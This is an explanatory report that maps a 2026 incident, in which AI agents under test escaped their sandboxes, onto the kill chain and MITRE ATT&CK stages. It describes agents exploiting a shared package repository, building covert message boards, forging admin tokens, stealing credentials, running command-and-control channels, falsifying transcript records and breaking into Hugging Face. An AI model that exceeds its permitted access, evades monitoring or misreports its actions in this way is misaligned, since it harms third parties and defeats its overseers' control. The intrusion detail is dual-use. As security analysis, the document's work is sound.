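# Do AI agents that escape a sandbox follow the stages of a human network intrusion?

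## What are the stages of a network intrusion, and what is a sandbox meant to stop?

A network intrusion is unauthorised entry into an organisation's computers, together with whatever the intruder does inside. It usually takes several steps. An intruder picks a target, gets a program running on one machine, finds out what that machine can reach, collects passwords, moves on to more useful machines and eventually takes or damages something. Defenders use models that divide this work into stages, so that organisations can compare attacks in the same terms and see where they might have caught the intruder sooner.

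An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can execute commands and act on the results. Developers usually confine agents to a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, especially when testing how well they can attack computer systems. In 2026 several developers disclosed that agents under test had left their sandboxes, or found them open, and broken into real systems. Here, "sandbox escape" means that an agent reaches systems or networks its operators meant the sandbox to block, whether it broke a barrier or someone left one open by mistake.

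### The kill chain

The older of the two standard models comes from Lockheed Martin, the American defence contractor. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, by three of the company's employees (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), is about well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal military, commercial or government secrets. Anti-virus software and patching did not stop these groups. Ordinary incident response also failed, the paper argues, because it started only after the break-in and treated each break-in as the result of one fixable flaw.

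Their alternative borrows from US military doctrine, which describes the targeting of an enemy as a chain of steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). It is a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole. An intruder also has a chain to complete, and here the defender does the interrupting. Hutchins and colleagues give it seven phases:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets.
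2. Weaponization: the intruder combines a remote-access program with a way of exploiting some weakness, often inside an ordinary-looking document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target. Between 2004 and 2010 Lockheed Martin's own response team mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB sticks.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs, thanks to a software flaw or a deceived user.
5. Installation: the intruder leaves a program behind that keeps the way in open.
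6. Command and control: the compromised machine contacts a server outside, and the intruder gains what the paper calls "hands on the keyboard" access.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder steals data, damages it, or uses the machine as a stepping stone to others.

A single working countermeasure at any of these stages defeats the attempt. The paper illustrates this with three attempts by the same group over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a previously unknown exploit in the process. In March the group reused the exploit but changed the packaging and the delivery, which got it past the defences at those two stages, but at least one other countermeasure still held. By June the defenders had countermeasures in place from weaponization through to command and control.

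The argument is sound for one attempt along one path, but less reassuring when an intruder has several paths open and can switch between them with little effort. Hutchins and colleagues assumed that switching would take substantial effort. In their account, an intrusion is worthwhile only if the intruder reuses tools and infrastructure, and every reuse gives the defender something to recognise.

### ATT&CK and the list of stages

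MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, began its catalogue ATT&CK in 2013 because its researchers were studying how to detect intruders already inside a network and needed a record of what such intruders do. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the reason for an action, a technique as the way of carrying it out, and a procedure as the particular form a technique took in a real case. For instance, credential access is a tactic, and guessing passwords is one technique for achieving it. From here on, "stage" means what MITRE calls a tactic.

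The entries rest mainly on public threat intelligence and incident reports, with some published research on methods close to those already in use. The catalogue therefore records what victims and security firms have chosen to publish. According to MITRE's *Updates* (October 2026), the current version contains 15 tactics and 227 techniques for enterprise networks, and draws on 57 documented campaigns. The October release also added techniques that involve AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

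The table restates MITRE's one-line definition of each tactic in plainer words, broadening some slightly, and matches each tactic to the nearest phase of the kill chain. The matches are approximate.

| Stage (ATT&CK tactic) | What the intruder is trying to do | Nearest kill-chain phase |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about a target from outside | Reconnaissance |
| Resource development | Set up servers, accounts or tools for the operation | Weaponization, in part |
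| Initial access | Get into the network | Delivery |
| Execution | Run malicious code | Exploitation |
| Persistence | Keep access after a restart, a clean-up or a changed password | Installation |
| Privilege escalation | Gain more rights on a system | None |
| Stealth | Hide, or pass for normal activity | None |
| Defense impairment | Break the tools and records that defenders rely on | None |
| Credential access | Obtain passwords, keys or tokens that belong to others | None |
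| Discovery | Map the environment from inside | None |
| Lateral movement | Go from one compromised system to others in the same network | Actions on objectives |
| Collection | Gather data of interest | Actions on objectives |
| Command and control | Send orders to compromised machines and get results back | Command and control |
| Exfiltration | Take data out of the network | Actions on objectives |
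| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data | Actions on objectives |

The list runs roughly from first contact to final damage, but MITRE describes the tactics as "unordered" because an intruder's aims change during an operation and a given intrusion may lack some of them altogether. MITRE also revises the list. Its *Updates* (April 2026) split defense evasion into two tactics, stealth, which means avoiding detection, and defense impairment, which means disabling defenses.

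Five of ATT&CK's stages have no phase of their own in the kill chain. An analyst who used only the kill chain would have to file discovery, privilege escalation and credential access under "actions on objectives", alongside the theft itself. Yet these three are the first steps left for anyone who already has code running inside, as an agent does from the start. ATT&CK is therefore better for describing what agents did, while the kill chain is still useful for its argument about links. Portland State University's *Adversary Models*, a course page on these frameworks, recommends much the same split for ordinary intrusions, with the kill chain describing the overall course of an attack and ATT&CK labelling each technique.

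Some of these terms are easy to confuse. Reconnaissance happens outside the target, while discovery happens inside it. A foothold is the first place inside where the intruder can run code. Privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a system, such as an administrator's instead of an ordinary user's, and credential access means obtaining someone else's identity. Either can lead to lateral movement. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, notes that an intruder who moves with valid stolen credentials and the network's own tools may be harder to spot than one who installs new software.

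MITRE also keeps a catalogue of attacks that involve AI systems, called ATLAS. The July 2026 edition lists 16 tactics, 14 of which refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK (MITRE, 2026). The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on one. MITRE added lateral movement only in October 2025. Before that, it apparently saw attacks on AI systems more as attacks on a model than as movement through a network.

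### An invented intrusion, stage by stage

Suppose a man wants the customer records of a furniture importer. He reads the firm's website and its employees' public profiles until he knows who handles invoices (reconnaissance). He rents a server and registers a web address that resembles a supplier's (resource development). He emails a fake invoice to a clerk (initial access). When she opens it, his program starts on her laptop (execution). The program restarts whenever the laptop does (persistence), uses the name of a routine updater (stealth) and contacts the rented server for instructions (command and control).

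He looks at what the laptop can reach and finds a file server that he cannot open (discovery). He uses an unpatched software flaw to get administrator rights on the laptop (privilege escalation), which let him find a password that a technician left there (credential access). He uses the password to enter the file server (lateral movement), but the customer records are not there. He looks around again (discovery), finds another exposed password in a shared folder (credential access) and uses it to enter the database server (lateral movement). There he switches off the logging (defense impairment), gathers the records into one file (collection) and sends it to his own server (exfiltration). He damages nothing, so there is no impact stage.

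The intruder went through discovery, credential access and lateral movement twice, and everything after the first paragraph would fall into the kill chain's seventh phase. But the chain's main argument still holds. A mail filter that caught the invoice would have ended the attempt. A rule that stopped laptops from contacting unknown servers would have more or less ended it too, because his program on the clerk's machine could not have received commands.

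### What a sandbox consists of

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, writes that an agent's sandbox has to protect the files, running processes, network and credentials within the agent's reach. The survey treats this as separate from the question of the model's goals. Even a well-behaved model can do harm if nothing limits its actions, and the system around a manipulated model can prevent harm by blocking what it tries to do. A list of forbidden commands is a poor substitute for such limits. In one study that Rashidi reviews, an automated search found ways around 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 such lists, depending on the kind of bypass.

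The most common kind of sandbox is a container. NIST (2017), the US standards institute, describes containers as combining operating-system virtualization with the packaging of application software. A program in a container sees its own files, processes and network, as if it had a computer to itself, but every container on a machine shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls what each program may do. MITRE's *TID-207*, an entry on container escape in a separate MITRE catalogue, lists flaws in the kernel or container-management software, overly broad permissions and other misconfigurations, any one of which can be enough to let code out.

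A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor isolates it from the real computer. According to *What is a container vs a virtual machine*, an explainer from the security firm SecureLayer7, a container's isolation is weaker because it relies on kernel settings, whereas the hardware helps enforce a virtual machine's isolation. A container's isolation therefore depends more on somebody getting the settings right. The firm suggests running containers inside virtual machines.

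How strongly operators isolate an agent depends on how much speed and convenience they can give up. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest companies that run models for others typically use small, fast virtual machines or put a second kernel between the agent and the host's kernel. Much open-source agent software, and much of what developers run on their own machines, relies on ordinary containers. The paper cites surveys that have catalogued more than 200 weaknesses in the software layers that make containers work, and the agents in its tests could exploit several kinds. For safety, the researchers ran those tests in a container inside a virtual machine, so that an agent that escaped the container would still be inside the virtual machine.

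An agent in a flawless virtual machine can still attack anything on the internet if the machine has an open connection. Egress control limits which outside destinations a system can reach. It is an old defence. Hutchins and colleagues list a firewall rule as the way to deny an intruder command and control, and NIST's container guide lists "unbounded network access from containers" as a risk, according to the headings reproduced in Sysdig's *NIST 800-190 Application Security Guide*. Few papers on agents have focused on it so far. Of the 39 papers that Rashidi sorts by main topic, five propose or evaluate isolation systems, six test whether agents can get out or can be led into risky actions, and one is about egress control.

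### Why every shared service is a possible way out

The strictest egress control is to allow no connection, but few useful tasks can be done that way. An agent that writes software needs other people's software to build on, so operators commonly provide a package repository, an internal server from which agents fetch it. An agent may also need a place to store its work and a service that scores the result. Some needs can be met from outside the sandbox. In the set-up of Marchand and colleagues, for example, software outside the sandbox communicates with the model and passes only the model's commands into the container, so the container needs no route to the model.

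Any service that remains reachable from the sandbox must accept requests from inside it, and is often useful because it can reach things that the sandbox cannot. A repository that fetches packages from the public internet on demand has an internet connection even if the agents that use it have none. If the repository's software has a flaw, an agent may be able to run code on the repository's machine, which is outside the sandbox. If the repository's permissions are too broad, the agent can get it to do things the agent could not do itself, without exploiting a flaw. Security engineers call a service in that position a confused deputy. A repository may also hold credentials for other systems. Because many agents use the same repository, anything that one agent can write there and another can read is a channel between sandboxes that the operator believes are separate.

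MITRE's catalogues support parts of this reasoning. *TID-207* includes excessive permissions in shared resources among the weaknesses that let code out of a container. ATLAS lists software repositories and container registries as places where attackers commonly collect information. It also addresses the confused deputy problem, advising that a tool shared by several agents act with the permissions and restrictions of the agent that calls it. But the ATLAS entries describe repositories as targets, and a repository can also be a way out of a sandbox. Even when an egress rule permits only a repository, a defender has to check what that repository can reach, because code in the sandbox may be able to reach the same systems through it.

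### Where intrusion and sandbox meet

*Escape to Host* (2021), a technique in MITRE's ATT&CK, describes a sandbox escape almost directly. An adversary breaks out of a container or virtual machine and reaches the host machine. MITRE classifies this as privilege escalation. From the host, the intruder may be able to enter other containers, establish persistence, move laterally or open a command-and-control channel. The technique is older than the agent cases, and MITRE's recorded examples, four pieces of software and the group TeamTNT, don't include an AI agent acting on its own.

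In January 2026, MITRE added a counterpart entry, *Escape to Host*, to ATLAS. It repeats the older definition and adds an AI-specific example, in which someone changes an agent's configuration so that its tools run on the host instead of in the sandbox. The July 2026 edition grades the technique "Demonstrated". MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced these grades to record how much evidence supports each technique. The lowest grade, "Feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research setting, and the highest, "Realized", means that it has been used in real attacks.

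Both entries are narrower than the term "sandbox escape", because they cover only a move from a container or virtual machine to its host. An agent that leaves through a package repository may never touch the host, and in ATT&CK's terms its route looks more like lateral movement. An agent that finds an internet connection someone forgot to close has not used an escape technique. Both entries also describe the actions of an "adversary", and people disagree about whether an agent counts as one if nobody told it to break out.

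An agent also starts further along than a human intruder. The man in the example had to do research, rent a server and deceive a clerk before he could run one command inside the firm. An agent can run code from the start because its operator lets it do so as part of the job. Marchand and colleagues observe that initial access is no barrier for it. It often also has working credentials for the services its task requires, and MITRE warns in ATLAS that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. The agent therefore skips the first four phases of the kill chain, and the mail filters and wary employees that guard those phases do not help. Hutchins and colleagues urged defenders to catch intruders in the earliest phases, but in a sandbox the earliest phase available is usually discovery, when the agent starts to look around. Agents also begin legitimate tasks this way.

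This head start ends at the edge of the operator's own network. An agent that gets out and targets another organisation's computers has no account or foothold there, so it has to find a way in from outside like any other intruder.

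## How did OpenAI's agents get out of their test environment in 2026?

OpenAI uses sandboxes to train and test its models. Between May and July 2026, agents in those sandboxes reached the internet, took control of the package repository that supplied their software, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. By July 19 they also had administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Their main way out was the repository, which OpenAI had deliberately connected to the sandboxes.

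OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, gives the fullest account. It does not sort the events by ATT&CK tactic, and several of them match a stage only roughly. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) checked part of this account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. Their remit covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all their evidence dates from July 7 onwards, so the only source for the events of May and July 19 is OpenAI itself.

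### One repository for many sandboxes

Each agent worked in its own container, and OpenAI set network rules by type of task. Some agents had no internet access, while others could read web pages through a cache that enforced central rules. Agents working on separate tasks had no permitted way to contact one another.

Many of the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of JFrog Artifactory, a commercial package repository. The repository had an internet connection so that it could download packages, and many agents logged in to it with the same credential. This service therefore linked the sandboxes to the internet and to each other before any agent had exploited anything.

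### May: notes in the repository

Fortune (2026) traces the incident to May 7, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference, describes the same run as training rather than testing. The dated table in OpenAI's report starts on April 20, when agents wrote a file to the repository, but OpenAI does not link any later events to that file.

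On May 8 an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, but it could not open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI says it did not intend the task to be impossible. The agent looked for anything useful it could reach (discovery) and tried to make the repository fetch the documents. The attempt failed, but the agent wrote a file to the repository in the process.

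Four days later another agent was missing a protein database file. In reasoning that OpenAI published in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent considered leaving a note for other agents but judged that this would probably not work. It left one anyway: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On May 13 other agents probing the repository found notes like this and began to add their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board.

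The message board has no exact counterpart among ATT&CK's stages. It most resembles command and control, since it carried requests and results between machines, but no intruder used it to give orders. It also didn't require a software flaw. The shared credential let agents write to the repository as well as read from it, although they only needed to read from it to install packages. This oversight left the barrier between the sandboxes open. JFrog, which makes the repository, concludes in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that even a leftover upload credential can give agents a shared memory.

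The agents had to break the barrier to the internet. On May 26 they used a software flaw, and partly relied on information from the message board, to make the repository send requests to outside addresses for them, which made it a confused deputy. This is close to lateral movement, but the agents' code stayed in the sandbox and only their requests reached the other machine. OpenAI's table is not quite consistent about the date, because it also lists the first request to an arbitrary destination under June 4.

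On the same day, agents that did have access to the web cache found six Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed publicly (credential access). They used these to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service and sent a Google search through it (resource development, then command and control). Fifteen minutes later, they set up a second relay through the first, under another person's account. OpenAI found no evidence that this connects to the July break-in, but agents were already building infrastructure outside OpenAI six weeks before it, during work unrelated to hacking tests.

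### June 26 to July 6: administrator rights, an outage and a rebuild

On June 11, according to Willison, OpenAI began training a new model that it described as highly persistent, and the model's agents could read what earlier agents had left in the repository. The model appears to be the internal research model that drove most of the activity in July. On June 12, one of its agents got the repository to query its own internal interface and return its version number (discovery).

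The first full takeover came on June 26, during a test called ExploitGym. In each ExploitGym task, an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. Agents found that the repository incorrectly renewed access tokens, which identify who is making a request. Starting from the ordinary shared credential, they obtained a token with administrator rights (privilege escalation). Within 22 minutes, they used it to create two administrator accounts (persistence).

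The agents then installed plugins that let them run commands on the repository's server (execution). OpenAI dates the first confirmed use of these plugins to June 29. From then on, the agents had code running outside the sandbox, so this step fully qualifies as lateral movement. Agents also scanned the research network for other services (discovery). The scan set off an alert on June 27, but staff let the test continue.

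This part of the incident most resembles a conventional intrusion. An investigator who saw only the repository's records would find privileges gained without authorization, new accounts, added programs and a scan of the surrounding network, and would have little reason to suspect that the intruder wasn't human.

The intrusion ended by accident late on July 4, when the agents' traffic overloaded the repository and it stopped working. Under ATT&CK, an outage would count as impact, although OpenAI describes this one as a by-product of heavy use. Responders discovered an unauthorised account and the plugins the next day, took the repository offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on July 6 they brought a rebuilt repository online. They had removed the shared credential from agents' workloads, blocked the route to administrator rights and restricted the requests agents could make. The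 rebuild also erased the message board.

The responders' fix worked at first. Later on July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new repository failed. But the repository was still connected to the internet, and agents could still create things in it. Responders had closed the route to administrator rights, but the agents had not needed those rights to set up the message board or to first reach the internet.

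### July 7 to 9: out again

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, running at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC. At 00:06 on July 8, an agent taking a test opened a public bug-tracking page for an open-source project. Agents had again found a way to make the repository send requests for them, this time through a different, previously unknown flaw.

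JFrog calls speed of repair the leading factor in security and notes approvingly that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. The events only partly support this view. The patch fixed the old flaw, but the agents found another after less than a day of renewed testing. With thousands of agents trying things at once, changing methods evidently took far less effort than Hutchins and colleagues had assumed.

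At least two new message boards appeared on the same day. Some agents were exchanging messages through the repository by 17:00 UTC. At around 23:00 another agent, unaware of them, started the board that most agents later used. Agents could no longer upload notes as they had in May, so they created folders and wrote their messages in the folder names. Anyone who could reach the repository could create folders without logging in. JFrog's lesson about leftover credentials therefore applies better to the May board than to the July board, which needed no credentials.

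According to a reconstruction by Wijk and colleagues, the agent that started the second board had first searched the repository for leaked information and found that it could create folders. It made a few as tests. About seven hours later, it had concluded that it could not solve its task in the intended way, because the flaw it was supposed to use had no effect on anything else in the program. It had also noticed traffic from other agents in the repository and considered that they might be solving related tasks. It then created a folder whose name was a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

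It is unclear how far the agents rediscovered the idea of a board for themselves and how far training had led them to it. OpenAI says these agents came from a model that it had trained while the earlier board and internet access existed. It also reviewed one of that model's training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply as training went on. If training had taught the model to look for such channels, erasing the repository could not have removed that tendency. The transcript of the agent that founded the new board reads more like a step-by-step discovery, but a trained tendency might produce a transcript just like it.

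On July 9 an agent working on an ExploitGym task gained root, or full control, on the virtual machine around its sandbox. A second agent independently did the same later that night. This matches MITRE's Escape to Host technique, a form of privilege escalation. OpenAI does not name the weakness involved. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet but was blocked by OpenAI's egress controls, which it got around by exploiting the repository.

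Root on the virtual machine was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for getting out. Other agents had been online since the previous day without it, and the agent that had it still needed the repository. Two agents broke out of their containers, but the egress controls around the virtual machine stopped them from connecting directly. Those controls did not stop requests that went through a service with its own permission to connect.

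Once online, agents gathered what they needed to operate outside the test environment. In a public archive of leaked text, they found a credential for another company's storage account (credential access), and they used the account to store files and stolen data (resource development). They also took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet without a login. They used it as a base for the break-in at Hugging Face, which ran from July 10 to 13.

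### July 13 and 19: back into OpenAI's network

While some agents were inside Hugging Face, others returned to the repository. On July 13 they placed a malicious software package in the outside storage account and had the repository fetch it. Another previously unknown flaw in how the repository processed that type of package let them run code on its server (execution). There they read the key the repository uses to sign its access tokens (credential access) and forged an administrator's token (privilege escalation). Half an hour later they were using the token to list the repository's users, groups and permissions (discovery).

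The second large episode inside OpenAI came six days later. Several of its steps involved OpenAI's cluster, a group of jointly managed machines that run containers. A cluster administrator can start containers on any of these machines and give them almost any rights. The times below come from OpenAI's dated table.

| July 19, UTC | What agents did | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|
| 14:43 | Took tokens from a compromised machine and read 956 stored secrets, including keys to the repository and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Credential access |
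| 15:59 | Left a container on one of the repository's machines and gained root on the machine itself, through a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel | Privilege escalation |
| 16:35 | Started containers with far-reaching rights; one failed to open a copy of a machine's disk, and a second succeeded | Privilege escalation |
| 16:48 | Created an administrator account on the repository | Persistence |
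| 16:50 to 17:00 | Replaced parts of the running test environment with their own versions | Impact |
| 17:34 | Captured the flag with a working exploit | None, since this was the assigned task |

OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, three minutes after the last of these.

Two accounts from outside OpenAI describe a more orderly sequence of events that day. Willison, quoting the Black Hat talk, describes agents gaining root on one machine, moving through the rest of the environment (lateral movement), exploiting accounts with overly broad permissions and then becoming administrators of the cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also puts root access before the credentials. But OpenAI's table puts the theft of the 956 secrets more than an hour before the first confirmed root access to a machine. Most likely, at least two runs overlapped.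 In its written report, OpenAI attributes the cluster administration and the stolen secrets to a separate run by a different model. Merging the runs would therefore produce a sequence of stages that no single agent may have followed.

The kernel flaw was public, so the agents could retrieve an existing exploit and adapt it to their machine. Misconfigured permissions let them take control of the cluster. Agents also created public entry points to OpenAI's cloud environment, which may have exposed a small part of its internal systems to traffic from the internet.

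### Keys that earlier agents left behind

The other model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release, but its later training was different. Its agents searched a part of the repository's cache that was readable without logging in. Earlier agents had left the stolen signing key there, encrypted, along with what was needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. The new agents decrypted the key and made a new administrator's token, which the repository accepted.

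A signing key is more useful to an intruder than a password, because its holder can issue new credentials for as long as the service trusts the key, while a stolen password opens one account until the owner changes it. Even if responders had deleted every account and stopped every program that the agents had started, an agent that found the key could still have made itself an administrator. OpenAI seems to have learned of the theft only after July 19, so nobody had replaced the key.

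The episode resembles persistence, the stage of an intrusion in which intruders keep their access. Human intruders often do this with an implant, a program that stays on the victim's machine and lets them back in. The June agents had used new accounts and plugins in a similar way, but the rebuild removed them. OpenAI notes that the July 19 agents didn't need an implant because they could make new credentials at any time.

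The resemblance is limited because MITRE defines a tactic by the reason for an action, and no published evidence shows that the agents of July 13 stored the key so that a later model could return. They used the repository to share files with one another, and these files outlasted them. Access passed to another set of agents, running a different model, without any single intruder keeping it. The defender has the same problem whether or not the agents intended this, but looking for an implant would not have revealed it.

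The agents also used ordinary methods of persistence. On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down 311 areas of the repository that agents had used for messages.

### What the agents did not achieve

On July 9, an agent began one of the most ambitious plans, an attempt to replace a piece of software that OpenAI's tests relied on. Each target program in the tests ran from a container image, a stored package used to start a container. The agent used an unknown flaw in how the repository cached these images to make it store a tampered image under the name of a trusted one. If the test system had then started the agent's assigned target from that image, the agent could have run commands on the target and completed its task. ATT&CK classifies tampering with trusted software as initial access, and running the image would have been execution.

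OpenAI confirmed the swap but found no evidence that any other workload fetched or ran the image. Wijk and colleagues describe a larger effort based on the same idea. Agents built altered versions of many targets that they could exploit in the required way and loaded them into the cache, but they then needed a target to restart. Other agents pressured those with little budget left to crash their own targets as an experiment, even though this would almost certainly make them fail their tasks. The investigators never saw a swap succeed.

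It is unclear whether the attempt could have succeeded. OpenAI says a newly created or restarted target could have loaded the tampered image. Wijk and colleagues, who did not have time to study the mechanism, think it plausible that the targets would never have used that cache.

Agents also tried to falsify the record of what they did, which would count as stealth in an ordinary intrusion. Some learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, always on a small scale. In one test, the recorded command should have returned one word, but another came back. The researchers found no sign that agents had altered an existing record by July 13, but could not rule it out for later dates. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors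 ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the graders and monitors use a different record.

Some of the agents' attempts to gain higher rights also failed. On July 9 they obtained one-year access tokens for the repository but could not use them to get administrator rights, which they gained only through the package flaw of July 13. OpenAI reports that the agents did not affect customer data or the operation of its products.

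## What did the agents do inside Hugging Face, stage by stage?

When users upload datasets to Hugging Face, its servers process them, for instance to display the first rows. From July 10 to 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents abused this processing to run code on the production machines that run Hugging Face's live platform. From there they reached its credentials, several clusters, its private network and its source code. They were looking for material about the ExploitGym test.

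Hugging Face, OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues have each published an account of the intrusion. Hugging Face, the victim, released *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) two weeks after the intrusion ended. That account describes a single agent, although several hundred took part. The three accounts agree on the main sequence of events but differ on some times and quantities, and on the agents' goals.

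### How large the intrusion was

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that took place between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to the summary of its report quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. An interactive replay of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* gives the exact total as 17,613. The daily counts in the IT firm noze's digest of the report, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, add up to the same number.

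| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Taking over a base outside Hugging Face and setting up channels |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for a way in |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Running code, gaining root, reaching other clusters |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Removing data and clearing up |

Almost 44% of the actions fall on July 11, a Saturday. The count starts before the agents reached Hugging Face, because the company took much of the record from logs on the agents' outside base. According to a passage from the report that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, and most of the actions "went nowhere".

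In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent study of what the agents left on the public internet, reassembled more than 80,000 payloads (pieces of code and data) from a link-shortening service. This number is much larger than the earlier one, but it counts payloads rather than actions, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the intrusion was bigger than Hugging Face thought. Some of the material concerned OpenAI's own repository, and Hugging Face told the researchers that the payloads duplicated ones it already knew about.

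### July 9: a base on someone else's machine

According to Swarm traces, the agents' way out through OpenAI's package repository at first let them load web pages but not send anything. They worked around this by combining ordinary web services. They created almost a million links with a link shortener, and they got a service that takes screenshots of web pages to run their code in its own browser. This let them send requests to other sites, but the process was laborious.

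The unprotected test application at Modal, which served an older hacking benchmark called CyberGym, was a much better base. Hatagale explains in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, a digest from SecureLayer7, that the application compiled and ran any program a visitor submitted. The agents exploited poor checks on these submissions to run commands as root. This was a small intrusion against Modal's customer, with initial access, execution and privilege escalation. Within the larger intrusion into Hugging Face, it was resource development, because the agents used the machine to store tools, send commands and make outgoing connections.

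Hugging Face and OpenAI disagree about when the agents first gained root access. noze gives Hugging Face's time for the first root commands as 04:01 UTC on July 9, while OpenAI dates the first code execution to 08:30 and the first confirmed root access to 11:34. Hugging Face's time is probably more accurate, because the company had logs from the machine itself and OpenAI's own table shows an agent sharing full instructions for exploiting the application at 03:32.

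Root access on this machine gave the agents no direct route to Hugging Face's internal network. They still had to get in through Hugging Face's public services.

### July 10: fourteen exposed credentials

At 09:41 on July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on the platform (credential access). It confirmed that they allowed both reading and writing and posted them to the message board. The credentials belonged to ordinary users who had exposed them, so the agents didn't need to exploit a flaw in Hugging Face's software. The agents could do only what those users could do, such as upload datasets.

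The agents made little progress for the rest of the day. Wijk and colleagues describe them trying to create accounts, asking for access to private datasets and troubleshooting. Swarm traces adds that agents tried to build programs to solve CAPTCHAs, which websites use to block automated sign-ups.

A human intruder with the same 14 credentials would have been in much the same position, with a customer's access to the platform but no access to the company's internal systems.

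### July 11: leaked files, then running code

The agents got further by uploading datasets designed to mislead the software that processed them. Hatagale reports that an early attempt directed a worker, a program that processes datasets, to the cloud provider's metadata service, where a machine can obtain temporary credentials. The attempt failed because Hugging Face's software allowed only remote addresses on a permitted list.

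The next attempt was to read files on the worker's own disk, which the check did not cover because the list governed only remote addresses. The software followed a reference in an uploaded file without checking whether the uploader should see what it pointed to. At 04:38 on July 11, a production worker returned its configuration, including credentials for Hugging Face's own systems. By 05:04 those credentials were on the message board, and agents in other tests soon reproduced the leak.

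At this point the agents had not run any commands on Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the intrusion ended, described two ways of running code in its dataset processing. The later report corrected this, because the first only read files. With that correction, the agents held production credentials about eleven and a half hours before they executed anything. ATT&CK lists these stages in the opposite order, with execution well before credential access, and the invented intruder at the furniture importer followed ATT&CK's order.

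The agents spent part of the afternoon on a second kind of leak, which made a worker return a small piece of its memory, and on studying the cluster's access rules (discovery). An agent also confirmed that Hugging Face's software would evaluate text in one part of a dataset's description as code. It did not immediately use this flaw to run a command, but an agent did at 16:07, gaining the first foothold in the strict sense.

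According to OpenAI, agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers. Agents running the internal research model did most of this, but one running GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of OpenAI's commercial model with reduced safeguards, reproduced the exploit on a different worker.

### Orders through public web pages

Running one command at a time through a malicious dataset was slow. Later on July 11 an agent built a small control program and used the same flaw to start it on the workers (command and control). The program checked a public dataset on Hugging Face every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results there. When it started on a new worker, it first sent back a description of the machine and its network, along with temporary credentials and some database results.

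Blocking an outside server at the firewall would not have stopped this channel, because the workers contacted Hugging Face's own platform, which they presumably also had legitimate reasons to contact.

That dataset was only one of several channels, so shutting it would have left the others open. noze, following Hugging Face's report, names a public service for recording web requests as the main channel, with more than a hundred addresses that the agents used once each. Agents also used text-sharing sites, file-sharing services and a relay on Hugging Face's own hosting service. The security firm HiddenLayer found two public repositories that the agents had used. Its *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* lists 547 objects in them, of which the firm retrieved 510. These included four distinct command-and-control programs. OpenAI and Hugging Face therefore probably described different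 parts of the same set of channels.

The agents compressed and encrypted much of what they sent (stealth), but they left the key in their own logs. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face found after it worked out the encryption.

### Root, and a store of keys

The rule that had blocked the metadata service applied only to addresses in datasets, so code already running on a worker could still request credentials from the service directly. Agents did this, and the credentials identified them to the cluster as one of its own machines.

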